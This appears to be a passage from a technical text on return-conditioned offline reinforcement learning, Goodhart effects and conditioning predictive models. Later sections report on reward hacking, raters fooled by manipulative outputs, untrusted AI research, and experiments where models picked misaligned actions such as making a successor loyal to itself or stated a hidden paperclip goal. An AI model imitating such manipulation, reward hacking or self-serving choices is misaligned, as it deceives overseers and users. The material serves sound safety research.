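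Only a request for more than 10 points leads to the good branch, because the poor branch can't yield that much. The behaviour policy earns more than 10 points at most once in $10^{10}$ episodes, so the user would need about ten billion episodes to see it happen once. In general the number is about $10^{H/2}$, so every two extra steps multiply it by ten. Filtered behaviour cloning has the same difficulty, since only about one episode in ten billion would be worth imitating. Dynamic programming needs only examples of single steps, and the rewarded action in the good branch appears in about one episode in twenty.

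This example has no neural network, and a network might generalize from low returns to high ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves on a plane towards a goal region. The recorded behaviour was a random walk that drifted to one corner, and they changed only the reward between experiments. The return-conditioned methods did well when the reward increased gradually near the goal, though not as well as a Q-learning method called IQL, but they had difficulty when only the goal itself gave a reward.

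In the hardest version, each step in a ring around the goal subtracted 1 point, and reaching the goal added 1. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent more than one step in the ring, so its return was negative, and the data contained few positive returns, if any. The return-conditioned methods never learned to earn a positive return. With a gradual reward, every episode gives some information about which direction is better, which a network can use to generalise, but in the ring version the episodes that came closest to the solution often had some of the lowest returns.

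### Choosing a target that the data support

The simplest remedy is to replace any request above the dataset's maximum with the maximum. Nguyen and colleagues tried several fixed targets for RvS and found that no single rule worked best. The best target was 80% of the maximum on the Walker's medium data and the maximum itself on the two other Walker datasets. Finding these targets required running the policy in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. A fixed starting target also doesn't help after a slip halfway through an episode.

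#### Predicting which returns are possible

A model can instead predict the returns possible from its current situation and choose a high one. Chen and colleagues did this on their graph task. Their model estimated the probability of each path length $k$, and they multiplied it by $(T+1-k)^{10}$, where $T = 10$ was the length of the longest walk. The multiplier for a three-step path was therefore about 110 times that for a six-step path. A length with zero estimated probability stayed at zero.

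Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) made this the standard procedure in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, which describes a single model that plays up to 46 Atari games. At each step, the model predicts a distribution over returns, reweights it, samples a return and then predicts an action for it:

$$P(g \mid s, \text{expert}) \;\propto\; P(g \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{g - g_{\text{low}}}{g_{\text{high}} - g_{\text{low}}}\right), \qquad \kappa = 10.$$

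An exponential tilt, applied to the model's predicted returns, makes high returns more likely to be chosen as the target. Suppose returns are limited to between 0 and 100, and the model gives a return of 0 a probability of 60%, 50 a probability of 39.9%, and 100 a probability of 0.1%. After reweighting, the probabilities are about 1%, 72% and 27%. The target is usually still a return that the model considers fairly common. The model makes a new prediction after every step, so a mistake lowers the next target.

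This method is vulnerable to errors in small probabilities. If a return of 100 is actually impossible and its 0.1% probability is an error, the agent still conditions on that return in more than a quarter of its draws. A larger $\kappa$ makes this worse.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups this approach with newer work by Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) on optimising the target return. Both are meant to spare users from choosing the target by hand, since the agent imitates mediocre episodes if the target is too low, and a target that is too high falls outside the range of the training data.

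#### Using the best return recorded from each state

Liu and colleagues estimate the highest return that the data contain from the current state and request that return, instead of subtracting the reward received from the old target. After the slip in the ten-step example, the new target is 6, which matches recorded episodes, instead of 7. They prove that in theory the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy that follows the subtraction rule with a return from the data.

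With many states, the program has to estimate the maximum by regression. Liu and colleagues compare quantile regression with expectile regression, which uses unequally weighted squared errors. Suppose 10% of the runs through a state earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Quantile regression at a level of 0.95 gives the lowest return that at least 95% of runs don't exceed, which is 1. At a level of 0.85 it gives 0 and misses the successful runs. Expectile regression at the 0.95 level gives 0.68, a return that no run earned.

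In a maze where 10% of the recorded runs reached the goal, both methods worked with the quantile set to 0.95 and failed at 0.85. When only 1% of runs reached the goal, they needed 0.99. The user therefore still has to choose the quantile, and the right value depends on how rare good returns are. In environments with random outcomes, a high quantile can also select returns that came from luck.

On nine D4RL datasets, RvS averaged 58.2 with the best of the three fixed targets. It averaged 66.9 with targets from quantile regression and 65.3 with targets from expectile regression. The same change raised the Decision Transformer's average only from 74.7 to about 76.5, as expected for a model whose actions depend less on the target. On the two medium-sized mazes in Liu and colleagues' tests, every version of RvS scored below 1 out of 100, so a well-supported target doesn't make up for a lack of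 good episodes.

The method also allows only limited stitching. In the earlier delivery example, it would raise the robot's target at the junction but not at the depot, so half the runs would still go to the yard. Liu and colleagues describe a version that looks several steps ahead. They prove that, with enough steps, it finds the best policy the data allow.

### Training the model for high requests

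Nguyen and colleagues change the training instead of the target. They give high-return episodes more weight, without discarding the others, and they use a technique called conservative regularisation. It raises the return labels of the top 5% of episodes to at least the highest return in the data, then trains the network to predict the same recorded actions from these inflated labels. The network thus learns to imitate the best episodes when the target return is extremely high.

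They tested this with the expert's return as the target on every dataset. RvS's average score rose from 64.6 to 76.5, and its score on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data rose from −0.4 to 40.4. The Decision Transformer, which was already more reliable, improved from 66.7 to 71.9. With weighting alone, RvS's performance still fell quickly when the target exceeded the highest return in the data.

This remedy prevents a collapse but gives little improvement over the data. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, the repaired network scored 42.2, about the same as plain imitation. Nguyen and colleagues say that strong generalisation beyond offline data remains an open question and may not be possible.

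#### Q-ALIGN DT

Yang and Zhang's method uses estimated action values to decide what a higher request should mean. During training, it adds a random amount $\delta$ to the returns in the input and compares the action before the change, $\hat a$, with the action after it, $\hat a^{\delta}$. A critic, $Q$, estimates the value of both. The values should change in the same direction as the request:

$$\operatorname{sign}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s,\hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s,\hat a)\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

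If requesting a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value, the training loss includes the difference between the two estimates. Otherwise, there is no penalty. The method relies on the critic only to rank the two actions, because a critic trained on fixed data often gets the absolute values wrong.

The critic must estimate the value of behaviour better than the average in the data, so Yang and Zhang train it on the actions the policy would choose if conditioned on a somewhat higher return. Without this increase, the critic learns the value of the recorded behaviour, while a very large increase makes its training approach Q-learning. On HalfCheetah, a larger increase generally raised the score but made the policy follow its target return slightly less closely.

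They also prove that as the requested return goes to infinity, the policy approaches always choosing the action with the highest estimated value. An impossibly high request therefore makes the policy act much as Q-learning would, with the same risk of choosing an action because the critic overestimates its value. The proof assumes data that cover every possible action, which real datasets don't.

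In practice the method did much more than imitate its training data. On HalfCheetah's medium data it scored 65.3, compared with 42.6 for the Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang then tested a model trained on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data on a new task, where the robot had to match a given speed and the requested return was the only control. Scores closer to zero are better on this task. The model scored −142, compared with −765 for the Decision Transformer and −39 for a method trained on the speed task itself and given short expert examples. This is good evidence that the model had learned a usable relation between return and speed, although the critic supplied much of the information missing from the return labels.

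### Designing proteins and molecules

In design problems, the goal is to find something better than any example in the data. A biologist who has measured the brightness of several thousand fluorescent proteins wants one brighter than all of them. A design is a single decision, so no return-to-go can drift, but the user still asks for a score that no training example has.

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) approach this with two learned models in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*. A generative model gives each protein sequence a probability $p(x)$, which is high for realistic sequences. A predictor gives a range of likely brightness values for any sequence. If $S$ is the event that the brightness is at least some threshold, then

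$$p(x \mid S) \;=\; \frac{p(x)\,P(S \mid x)}{P(S)}.$$

This is well defined even if no measured protein reached the threshold. The two models give positive probability to sequences and brightness values that nobody has recorded, so there is no division by zero. But the answer now depends on how accurate the predictor is outside its training data.

$P(S)$ may also be so small that direct sampling would never find a suitable sequence. The method therefore starts with an easy threshold and raises it in rounds. In each round, it samples from the current model $q_t$, gives each sequence the weight

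$$w(x) \;=\; \frac{p(x)}{q_t(x)}\,P(S_t \mid x),$$

and fits the next model to the weighted samples. The ratio $p/q_t$ corrects for earlier rounds. If the current model already makes a sequence 50 times as likely as the original did, the ratio divides its weight by 50. Without this correction, each round would build on the previous one's selection, as in repeated quantilization, and the model could drift far from realistic proteins. With it, every round aims at the original distribution conditioned on a higher threshold.

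Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a more direct request in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*. Their diffusion model takes a target reward as input and generates a design by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Only a few designs have measured rewards, so a learned reward model labels the rest.

One theoretical analysis of reward-conditioned diffusion models splits the gap between the target and the reward achieved into three parts. The first is the reward model's error, which can grow as the target moves away from the measured designs. The second is the diffusion model's error in learning the conditional distribution. The third is the reward lost by generating designs outside the set of realistic ones. Raising the target can therefore increase the average reward up to a point and then stop helping.

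Such theories have to assume how design quality is distributed beyond the data. Suppose quality follows a standard bell curve, and each measurement adds independent noise with a quarter of that variance. Bayes' rule then gives an average quality of 0.8 times the requested score. A request for 3 gives 2.4, and a request for 6 gives 4.8, although a design that good appears only about once in a million draws. The formula applies to any request because the bell curve never reaches zero. If real designs stop improving at 3, a few thousand measurements will probably not reveal the limit, and a request for 6 will return designs with a predicted average quality of 4.8 but an actual quality of at most 3.

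New measurements can correct this. In *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024) analyse a diffusion model that generates designs, gets new information about the objective at those designs, and trains on them before the next round. They prove that this process approaches the best possible design if the objective is concave, so that it has no separate peaks. They also find that guidance with a fixed dataset trades off a high score against closeness to the training data. Upside-down reinforcement learning uses a similar loop, and each round of new episodes shows whether the requested return was possible.

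## When a very high score has an unwanted explanation

Most scores measure what people want only approximately. A rater can overlook a mistake in a confident answer, and a grading program can reward length. One can write such a proxy score $U$ as the true quality $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

A high score can therefore reflect high quality, a large scoring error, or both. A perfectly trained model asked for a high score produces overrated outputs exactly as often as they occur among the high-scoring outputs in the data. This happens even if the requested score is common and the same output always gets the same score, so the problem is separate from unreachable targets and luck.

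### One overrated output in a thousand

Suppose the quality of a model's outputs follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scoring program overrates one output in a thousand by 10 points, whatever its quality, and scores the rest correctly. The table shows what a user gets by conditioning on a score above various cutoffs.

| Score above | Share of all outputs | Overrated outputs among them | Average quality |
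|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6% | 1.52 |
| 2.05 | 2.1% | 4.7% | 2.30 |
| 2.4 | 0.9% | 11% | 2.43 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 97% | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.10% | almost 100% | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.002% | almost 100% | 2.37 |

At a cutoff of 2.05, the errors do little harm. Quality peaks at a cutoff of about 2.4 and then collapses, because outputs that deserve such high scores quickly become rare, while overrated ones still make up one in a thousand of all outputs. A correctly scored output reaches 8 less than once in $10^{15}$ draws, so nearly everything above 8 is overrated and hardly better than an unselected output. The 1/q cap on how much more likely an output can become still holds, but a cutoff of 8 keeps only one output in a thousand, so the cap allows overrated outputs to become up to a thousand times more likely.

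The result is different when the user requests one exact score. Overrated outputs mostly score between 8 and 12, so a request for exactly 5 avoids nearly all of them and gives an average quality of about 5. But at exactly 6, 96% of the outputs are overrated. An overrated output with a score of 6 has a true quality of −4, so the average drops to −3.6. The user would have to know where the errors lie to choose a good score. Also, only about one output in 3.5 million has a true quality above 5, so few datasets would contain any.

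### What happens at the extreme

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied when this is true in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). They model optimisation as conditioning on $U \ge t$, assume that quality and error are independent, and ask what happens to average quality as the cutoff $t$ grows without limit.

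The answer depends on how quickly very large values become rare in each of the two distributions, that is, on their tails. A normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the average are also at least 5 above it. With a heavy tail, each additional point reduces the probability by a smaller and smaller fraction. If the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, 97% of the errors above 100 are also above 101.

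The most likely way to reach an extreme score depends on how quality and error are distributed. If both are normal with the same spread, an extreme score most likely combines a fair amount of each, and on average half of it is real quality. If error has a much heavier tail than quality, an extreme score most likely comes from a single enormous error on an output of ordinary quality.

The follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves two theorems. In the first, conditioning eventually achieves nothing:

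$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

This requires quality to have a finite average and the error to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, almost always only one of them is large. The error's tail must also be heavier than the quality's by more than a linear factor, so that $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$.

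In the second theorem, the average quality grows without limit. The theorem assumes that quality has a finite average and no upper bound, and that the error's tail is light enough for $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ to go to zero, as it does for normal or bounded errors.

The example with the overrated outputs falls under the second, favourable theorem, because its error never exceeds 10. Quality grows without limit once the cutoff passes 12, since an overrated output then also needs real quality. But to do better than the first peak, the user has to select about one output in 50,000, and every cutoff between 4 and 10 gives poor results. The theorem's guarantee about the limit therefore doesn't make any particular high cutoff safe.

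#### When errors depend on quality

If scoring errors are independent of quality, conditioning on a high score never makes average quality worse than it would be without selection. If they aren't independent, conditioning can lower average quality, even when the scores are correct on average at every level of quality. A reader who reviewed the first post calls independence implausible, because a proxy usually works in ordinary situations and fails in unusual ones. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but still fall for one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

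Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a small example of such dependence. Quality is standard normal, and the score is exact except for mediocre outputs, with a quality between −1 and 1, which get a normal error with a variance of 4. All the tails are light and the errors average zero, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs with large errors. The average quality can't grow without limit as it would with independent errors. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the stated distributions give 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors.)

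Dependence between quality and error can also make matters much worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse a case where worse outputs tend to get larger errors and the errors have a heavy tail. Quality averages 1 without selection and cannot fall below zero. For one choice of the tail, the average falls to about 0.0001 at a cutoff of 100, and it approaches zero as the cutoff rises. When quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, they find that average quality still rises with the cutoff, whatever the correlation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the harmful case the strong Goodhart regime.

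Thomas and Kwa apply their result to a plan for getting research from an untrusted AI, in which people sample documents and keep those that human raters score highly. In their model, this works only if the raters' errors don't have a much heavier tail than document quality. That condition is hard to check in practice because events in the tail hardly ever appear in a test.

### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

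Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a language model close to the original during training, can fail completely when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed.

Suppose the original model's rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so it produces a reward above a million once in $10^{18}$ draws. A second model raises the total probability of those outputs to 1 in 100,000 and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Their average reward is 1.5 million, so the second model's average reward is higher by 15. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.0003, because 99.999% of its outputs come from nearly the same distribution as before. If errors caused the rewards above a million, the true quality has hardly changed.

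Moving further out along the tail can make the average reward as high and the divergence as low as one likes. The exponential tilt is undefined for such a reward because its normalising sum is infinite. Conditioning on the top 1% can't produce this particular failure, because it makes no output more than 100 times as likely, and the change here is ten-trillion-fold.

When the reward has light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward, which rules out the trick. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises the true quality without limit.

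Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed in most tests, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-reward sequences. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Conditioning with the same divergence would keep the best output in about 600,000 and raise the reward far more.

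This is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't explain why earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that true quality falls when training optimizes a learned reward too strongly. That shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

The theorem shows that bad policies with little divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary training to raise both the reward and the divergence, so some of the improvement may be real. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence. Once a model gets most of its reward from rare, badly overrated outputs, it can increase its reward more by making those outputs more extreme than by improving the rest.

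Limiting the reward to a fixed range avoids heavy tails but can introduce a different error. If a stock-trading system's rewards are clipped, for example, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward. A bounded error can also still spoil the results over a wide range of cutoffs, as the overrated outputs show.

### Setting the cutoff by how reliable the score is

Charlie Steiner argues that conditioning on ratings is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models, partly because it preserves the variety of their outputs. If the user asks for a high score that people still regularly achieve, he expects the model to exploit raters' biases less than one trained to maximize the score. But he adds that conditioning also exploits raters, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. He thinks the problem comes from the highest-scoring policies,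 whichever method finds them. Marks's moving percentile therefore doesn't remove the problem, because it still reaches extreme scores, though gradually.

This leaves open how high a score is safe to request. Jeremy Gillen proposes calculating the cutoff from a measurement of the score's reliability. Instead of a single score, his system gives each policy $\pi$ a probability distribution $\phi$ over its possible true values. People then evaluate a sample of ordinary policies, drawn from the base distribution $\gamma$, to check how much probability $\phi$ gave to the right answers. This yields a bound $B$ on the average prediction error:

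$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\gamma}\big[-\log \phi(V_{\text{true}}(\pi) \mid \pi)\big] \;\le\; B.$$

If the agent selects the top fraction $q$, the average error can rise to at most $(B+C)/q$, where $C$ is a constant that keeps the error from being negative. The proof is the same as for hidden costs. Gillen's method chooses the policy distribution with the highest average true value under the worst assignment of true values within this limit. A more reliable score allows stricter selection. The result is often an ordinary quantilizer, but when the estimates for the top-scoring policies are too uncertain, the method also excludes the highest-scoring policies.

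Taylor's simpler guarantee subtracts $k/q$ from the average score. In the example with overrated outputs, the score is too high by 0.01 points on average. With $k = 0.01$, the guarantee is highest for the top 0.9% of outputs, which is also where the true quality peaks. If the user only knows that the average error is at most 0.1, the guarantee is highest for the top 17%, where the true quality averages 1.48 instead of 2.43. Such a loose bound is realistic. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a digit classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%, and he assumed a similar gap in his own toy examples.

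Underestimating the error is more dangerous. A test on 500 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none of the overrated ones, and someone who took that result at face value would set no limit on selection. A proper statistical bound is looser because it has to allow for rare errors that the test missed. The test must also use the same base distribution as the agent.

Readers of the proposal raised two further objections. One is that developers will always be tempted to select a little more strictly than the calculation allows. The other is that almost any penalty, including the KL penalty, is the best response to some worst case, so what matters is which worst case resembles the errors in real scores. Gillen replies that his version at least derives the cutoff from evidence, whereas the original quantilizer leaves it to the designer's judgement.

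Work on best-of-n sampling looks for a similar stopping point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the true reward stops rising. Under the paper's conditions, the true reward has only one peak, so it is practical to search for it by adjusting, for example, the number of samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a pessimistic approach to selection with a single reward model, without retraining it. The paper also notes earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

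### When the likeliest author is an AI

A score can be completely accurate and still have an unwanted explanation, because a model that predicts excellent work also has to predict who would produce it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues develop this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. It has six premises:

1. The model is a predictor. To continue a text well, it estimates the circumstances behind it, such as who wrote it and when.
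2. Users can condition only on observations. They can show the model a paper that claims to solve a problem, but they can't specify that the claim is true.
3. The model gives some probability to AI authors, including ones more capable than any in its training data.
4. Better work makes an AI author more likely. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game pointed to exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly pointed to a computer.
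5. Some highly capable AIs would be misaligned and would write text that manipulates its readers.
6. Even a rough imitation of such text is dangerous. Nobody should trust advice from a person who is doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence.

If all six hold, asking a model for work beyond human ability can lead it to imitate a misaligned AI, even though nothing has gone wrong in its training or inference.

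The arithmetic is similar to that for the overrated outputs. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a hidden, malign superintelligence that would certainly produce whatever the user requests. If people would produce the requested work with probability 1 in 1,000, then, given that the work appears, the probability that the AI produced it is about 1%, but this rises to 99% if people would produce the work with probability 1 in 10 million. The probability that such an AI already exists therefore limits how unlikely a request can safely be.

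#### Doubts about the premises

The first premise is uncertain for models trained further after pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that such models are still predictors, but they aren't sure, especially when the further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The fourth premise depends on which other explanations are available. A model asked for a brilliant solution to an open problem might infer that the text is fiction, or a paper that exaggerates. GPT-3.5 continued the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" by explaining that no single solution exists. Hubinger and colleagues also mention a harmless possibility, that the model predicts text from a world in which human research has progressed further, which would limit how strange its explanations become.

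The argument is also weaker for requests for a top percentile of the data than for requests for quality beyond the data. If AI systems wrote 0.1% of a dataset, they could have written at most 10% of its top 1%, even if all their work is excellent. This limit doesn't apply to requests for quality that no human author has reached.

#### Proposed remedies

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several ways to keep the model predicting people, and find a weakness in each.

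| Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Accept only outputs that a program can verify, such as formal proofs | Few useful outputs can take this form, and the verifier may have flaws |
| Describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for example after a disaster at chip factories | An AI that already exists could have faked the evidence |
| Train on older data and predict only the past | This rules out much useful data and many useful requests |
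| Describe a world where developers build AI by a safer method | Someone has to know such a method already |
| Split the task into many smaller requests, each of them plausible | The risks can add up, and feeding the answers back in makes the next request implausible |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may get through, and an AI could persuade people to write what it wants |
| Ask the model how best to condition it | The user needs a reason to trust that answer |

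The last option is to ask for less. A user can make increasingly demanding requests and stop when the answers no longer improve. A request beyond the model's ability makes an AI author more likely without getting better work. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning can extend the safe range from the work of an average person to that of the most capable human groups, but they don't expect it to be safe beyond that.

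#### Evidence from 2026

Recent experiments test what happens once a model treats the author as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amount of text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor loyal to itself. For two of the models, about 1% of the training data consisted of invented documents in which AIs behave well or badly in similar scenarios. A second set of questions had no matching documents.

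| Training data | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The models' choices clearly depended on how their training data portray AI. This supports the part of the argument about imitation, although the added misaligned documents had a small effect that didn't extend to the second set of questions. The large effect of the positive documents also suggests a practical way for developers to make aligned AIs more likely, by changing what the model expects of AI authors before anyone conditions it. The effect persisted after further training as a chat assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with positive documents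 chose the misaligned option 9% of the time on the matching questions, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) collect evidence that language models infer what kind of character is speaking. In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal it should hide, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. They doubt that anything in its later training rewarded that goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar depictions of AI. They also discuss models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because the same code no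 longer implied a malicious author.

Both works support the idea that a model infers an author's character from the evidence it has. Neither tests the fourth premise, that a request for exceptional quality leads a model to infer an AI author, because in both cases the model already had evidence that an AI was speaking. Hubinger and colleagues describe a technique that could test this. Developers would insert tags giving each document's source and date at random points in the training text. They could then ask the model for work of increasing quality, start a new tag, and see which source and date it predicts.

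## Where the selection happens, and whether the model has a goal

A search compares candidates each time someone uses it, while a conditioned model produces a single output without comparing any. With perfect training, that output is still as strongly selected as if someone had drawn many and kept a good one. Most of the selection happens during training. Whoever sets the target does some of it, and some may happen inside the network, where it is hard to see. If the network computes how to reach the requested return, it begins to look like a system with a goal.

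### Repeated sampling, paid for in advance

Suppose a user draws from the base model until an output passes a cutoff, and a share q of all outputs pass. The user ends up with a particular passing output y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and the next one is y. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-q)^{k-1}\,P(y) \;=\; \frac{P(y)}{q},$$

which is the probability of y under exact conditioning. The two methods therefore give the same outputs and differ only in cost. Redrawing takes 1/q generations and scorings on average for every output the user wants, while the conditioned model takes one generation and no scoring.

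The conditioned model needs this work done during training. If one output in a million passes, a dataset with 100 passing examples needs about 100 million scored outputs. Redrawing is better for someone who wants only ten good outputs, since it takes about ten million draws. Getting a million good outputs that way would take about a trillion draws, so training then requires far less work. A network that generalises from lower-scoring outputs can also manage with fewer passing examples.

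Srivastava and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for actions. Computing the exact policy for a command takes "a rather expensive search procedure over the entire dataset", so they train a network to approximate the policy instead. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer, but expresses doubt that the advantage over the plain model is worth the computation.

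Redrawing has the advantage of scoring every output it returns. If a conditioned model has learned the wrong association between behaviour and score, nobody notices until someone scores its outputs.

For actions, the two methods are equivalent only in deterministic environments. Redrawing a whole episode means restarting the environment and keeping an attempt in which the random outcomes were favorable. A policy that conditions at each step can't redraw those outcomes, as in the earlier example with the rare action C.

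Text doesn't have this problem, because the only randomness is in the model's own draws. The reweighting formula applies to each token, so the model has to favour tokens that more often lead to a high-scoring text. Suppose an answer can open with either of two words, equally common in the base model, and 30% of the continuations score high after the first word and 10% after the second. The conditioned model should pick the first word 75% of the time. To do this, it needs the equivalent of a forecast over all possible continuations. Redrawing gets that information by finishing the texts, while a network must have learned it from similar openings or work it out during generation.

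### Selection outside the network

Selection also happens when a person or rule sets the target return. This is explicit in some of the methods described earlier, such as the Value-Guided Decision Transformer, which compares several target returns at every step.

A Decision Transformer also never follows a fixed plan, because the program conditions it again after every action, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. After a setback, the program therefore prompts the network for the actions that people or agents took when they recovered from such a setback. The target is stored in a variable outside the network, and ordinary code subtracts the rewards from it, even though the behavior looks like persistent pursuit of a goal.

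When the agent also learns from its own episodes, as in upside-down reinforcement learning, the loop selects again by raising the target. In a comment on Marks's proposal, Korbak points out that the improvement depends on access to the real environment and its rewards. If the model just generated whole episodes, including the states and rewards, and then trained on them, its average update would be zero:

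$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(x)\big] \;=\; \sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(x)}{\pi(x)} \;=\; \nabla \sum_x \pi(x) \;=\; \nabla 1 \;=\; 0.$$

If a model that writes A 70% of the time is trained on its own samples, about 70% of the training set is A and the model learns nothing new. Its behavior changes only if something other than the model determines which samples count as good. In Marks's proposal, the environment does this by returning a real reward for each episode.

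### Trajectory Transformer keeps the search

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced a very similar model, the Trajectory Transformer, in the same month as the Decision Transformer. The model is trained on recorded episodes, and the selection happens in an explicit search over its predictions. It splits every state and action into separate numbers, rounds each to one of a fixed set of values, and treats each value as a token. For a robot with 11 state measurements and 3 joint forces, it uses 16 tokens per step, including the reward and the return-to-go, while the Decision Transformer uses three.

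Janner and colleagues' Trajectory Transformer learns to predict all of these tokens, so it has to learn what happens after an action. The Decision Transformer learns to predict only the actions, a difference that *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also stresses. For a simulated humanoid robot, the Trajectory Transformer's predictions looked the same as real movement even after 100 steps, while the standard model it was compared with was accurate for a few dozen at most.

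To choose an action, the program uses beam search, a method that language models use to find likely sentences:

1. It samples several likely next steps from the current state, each with an action, a reward and a new state.
2. It scores each partial episode by the reward so far plus the predicted return-to-go.
3. It keeps a fixed number of the best, extends each by another step, and repeats this up to a chosen horizon.
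4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then starts again from the new state.

Suppose one partial episode has earned 3 points and the model predicts 4 more, while another has earned 1 and the model predicts 8 more. The search ranks the second higher because its predicted total is 9 rather than 7, even though it has earned less so far. Because the candidates come from the model's own distribution, the search rarely evaluates actions unlike those in the data. This reduces but does not eliminate the usual danger that a search exploits errors in its model.

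On the nine D4RL datasets, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 and the Decision Transformer 74.7. Search may not account for the gap, because the two models also differ in what they predict and how they represent numbers. Rounding the numbers more crudely lowered the Trajectory Transformer's average to 72.6. Search made a clearer difference on the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of several recorded routes and gets a reward only at the goal. The Trajectory Transformer's return-to-go predictions were too uninformative to guide the search on these tasks, so Janner and colleagues used action values from the Q-learning method IQL. The combination averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for IQL alone and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer.

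Choosing one action by reward search could take several seconds, which is too slow to control most robots in real time. The same network design also works with conditioning instead of reward search. When Janner and colleagues put a desired final state at the start of the sequence, a search for likely continuations led to that state without using rewards.

### Planning inside the network

A conditioned network may still do something like this search internally. Predicting a strong chess player's next move in a position nobody has played before is hard without considering where the moves lead. Training for accurate prediction could therefore produce a network that looks ahead, even though nobody programmed it to.

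There is good evidence that networks can learn this. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises work by Jenner and colleagues, who found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves up to three ply ahead (a ply is one player's move). This is close to conditioning on success, because Leela's network learns to imitate moves chosen by a search. The same paper also describes a network for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, whose internal state encodes the sequence of box moves that solves the level. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changing a Sokoban agent's internal plan made it form and carry out a different one. But that agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what return conditioning produces.

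The evidence from language models is weaker and depends on the task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to predict words the model had not yet written. In general text, the probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The paper looks for signs of planning in rhymed verse instead, where the end of a line constrains what comes before it.

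A successful probe doesn't prove planning either. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that information about the future may just be anticipation, or something the network needs for the current word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore also requires that the information affect what the model writes next. In one experiment, probes predicted which animal a model would name in its next sentence. The researchers then copied the internal activity at the end of one prompt into another prompt, which should have carried the animal over if the model had been planning. It didn't do so reliably, so they concluded that the model probably wasn't planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds that planning should involve considering several possible continuations, and says it is unclear to what extent language models do this.

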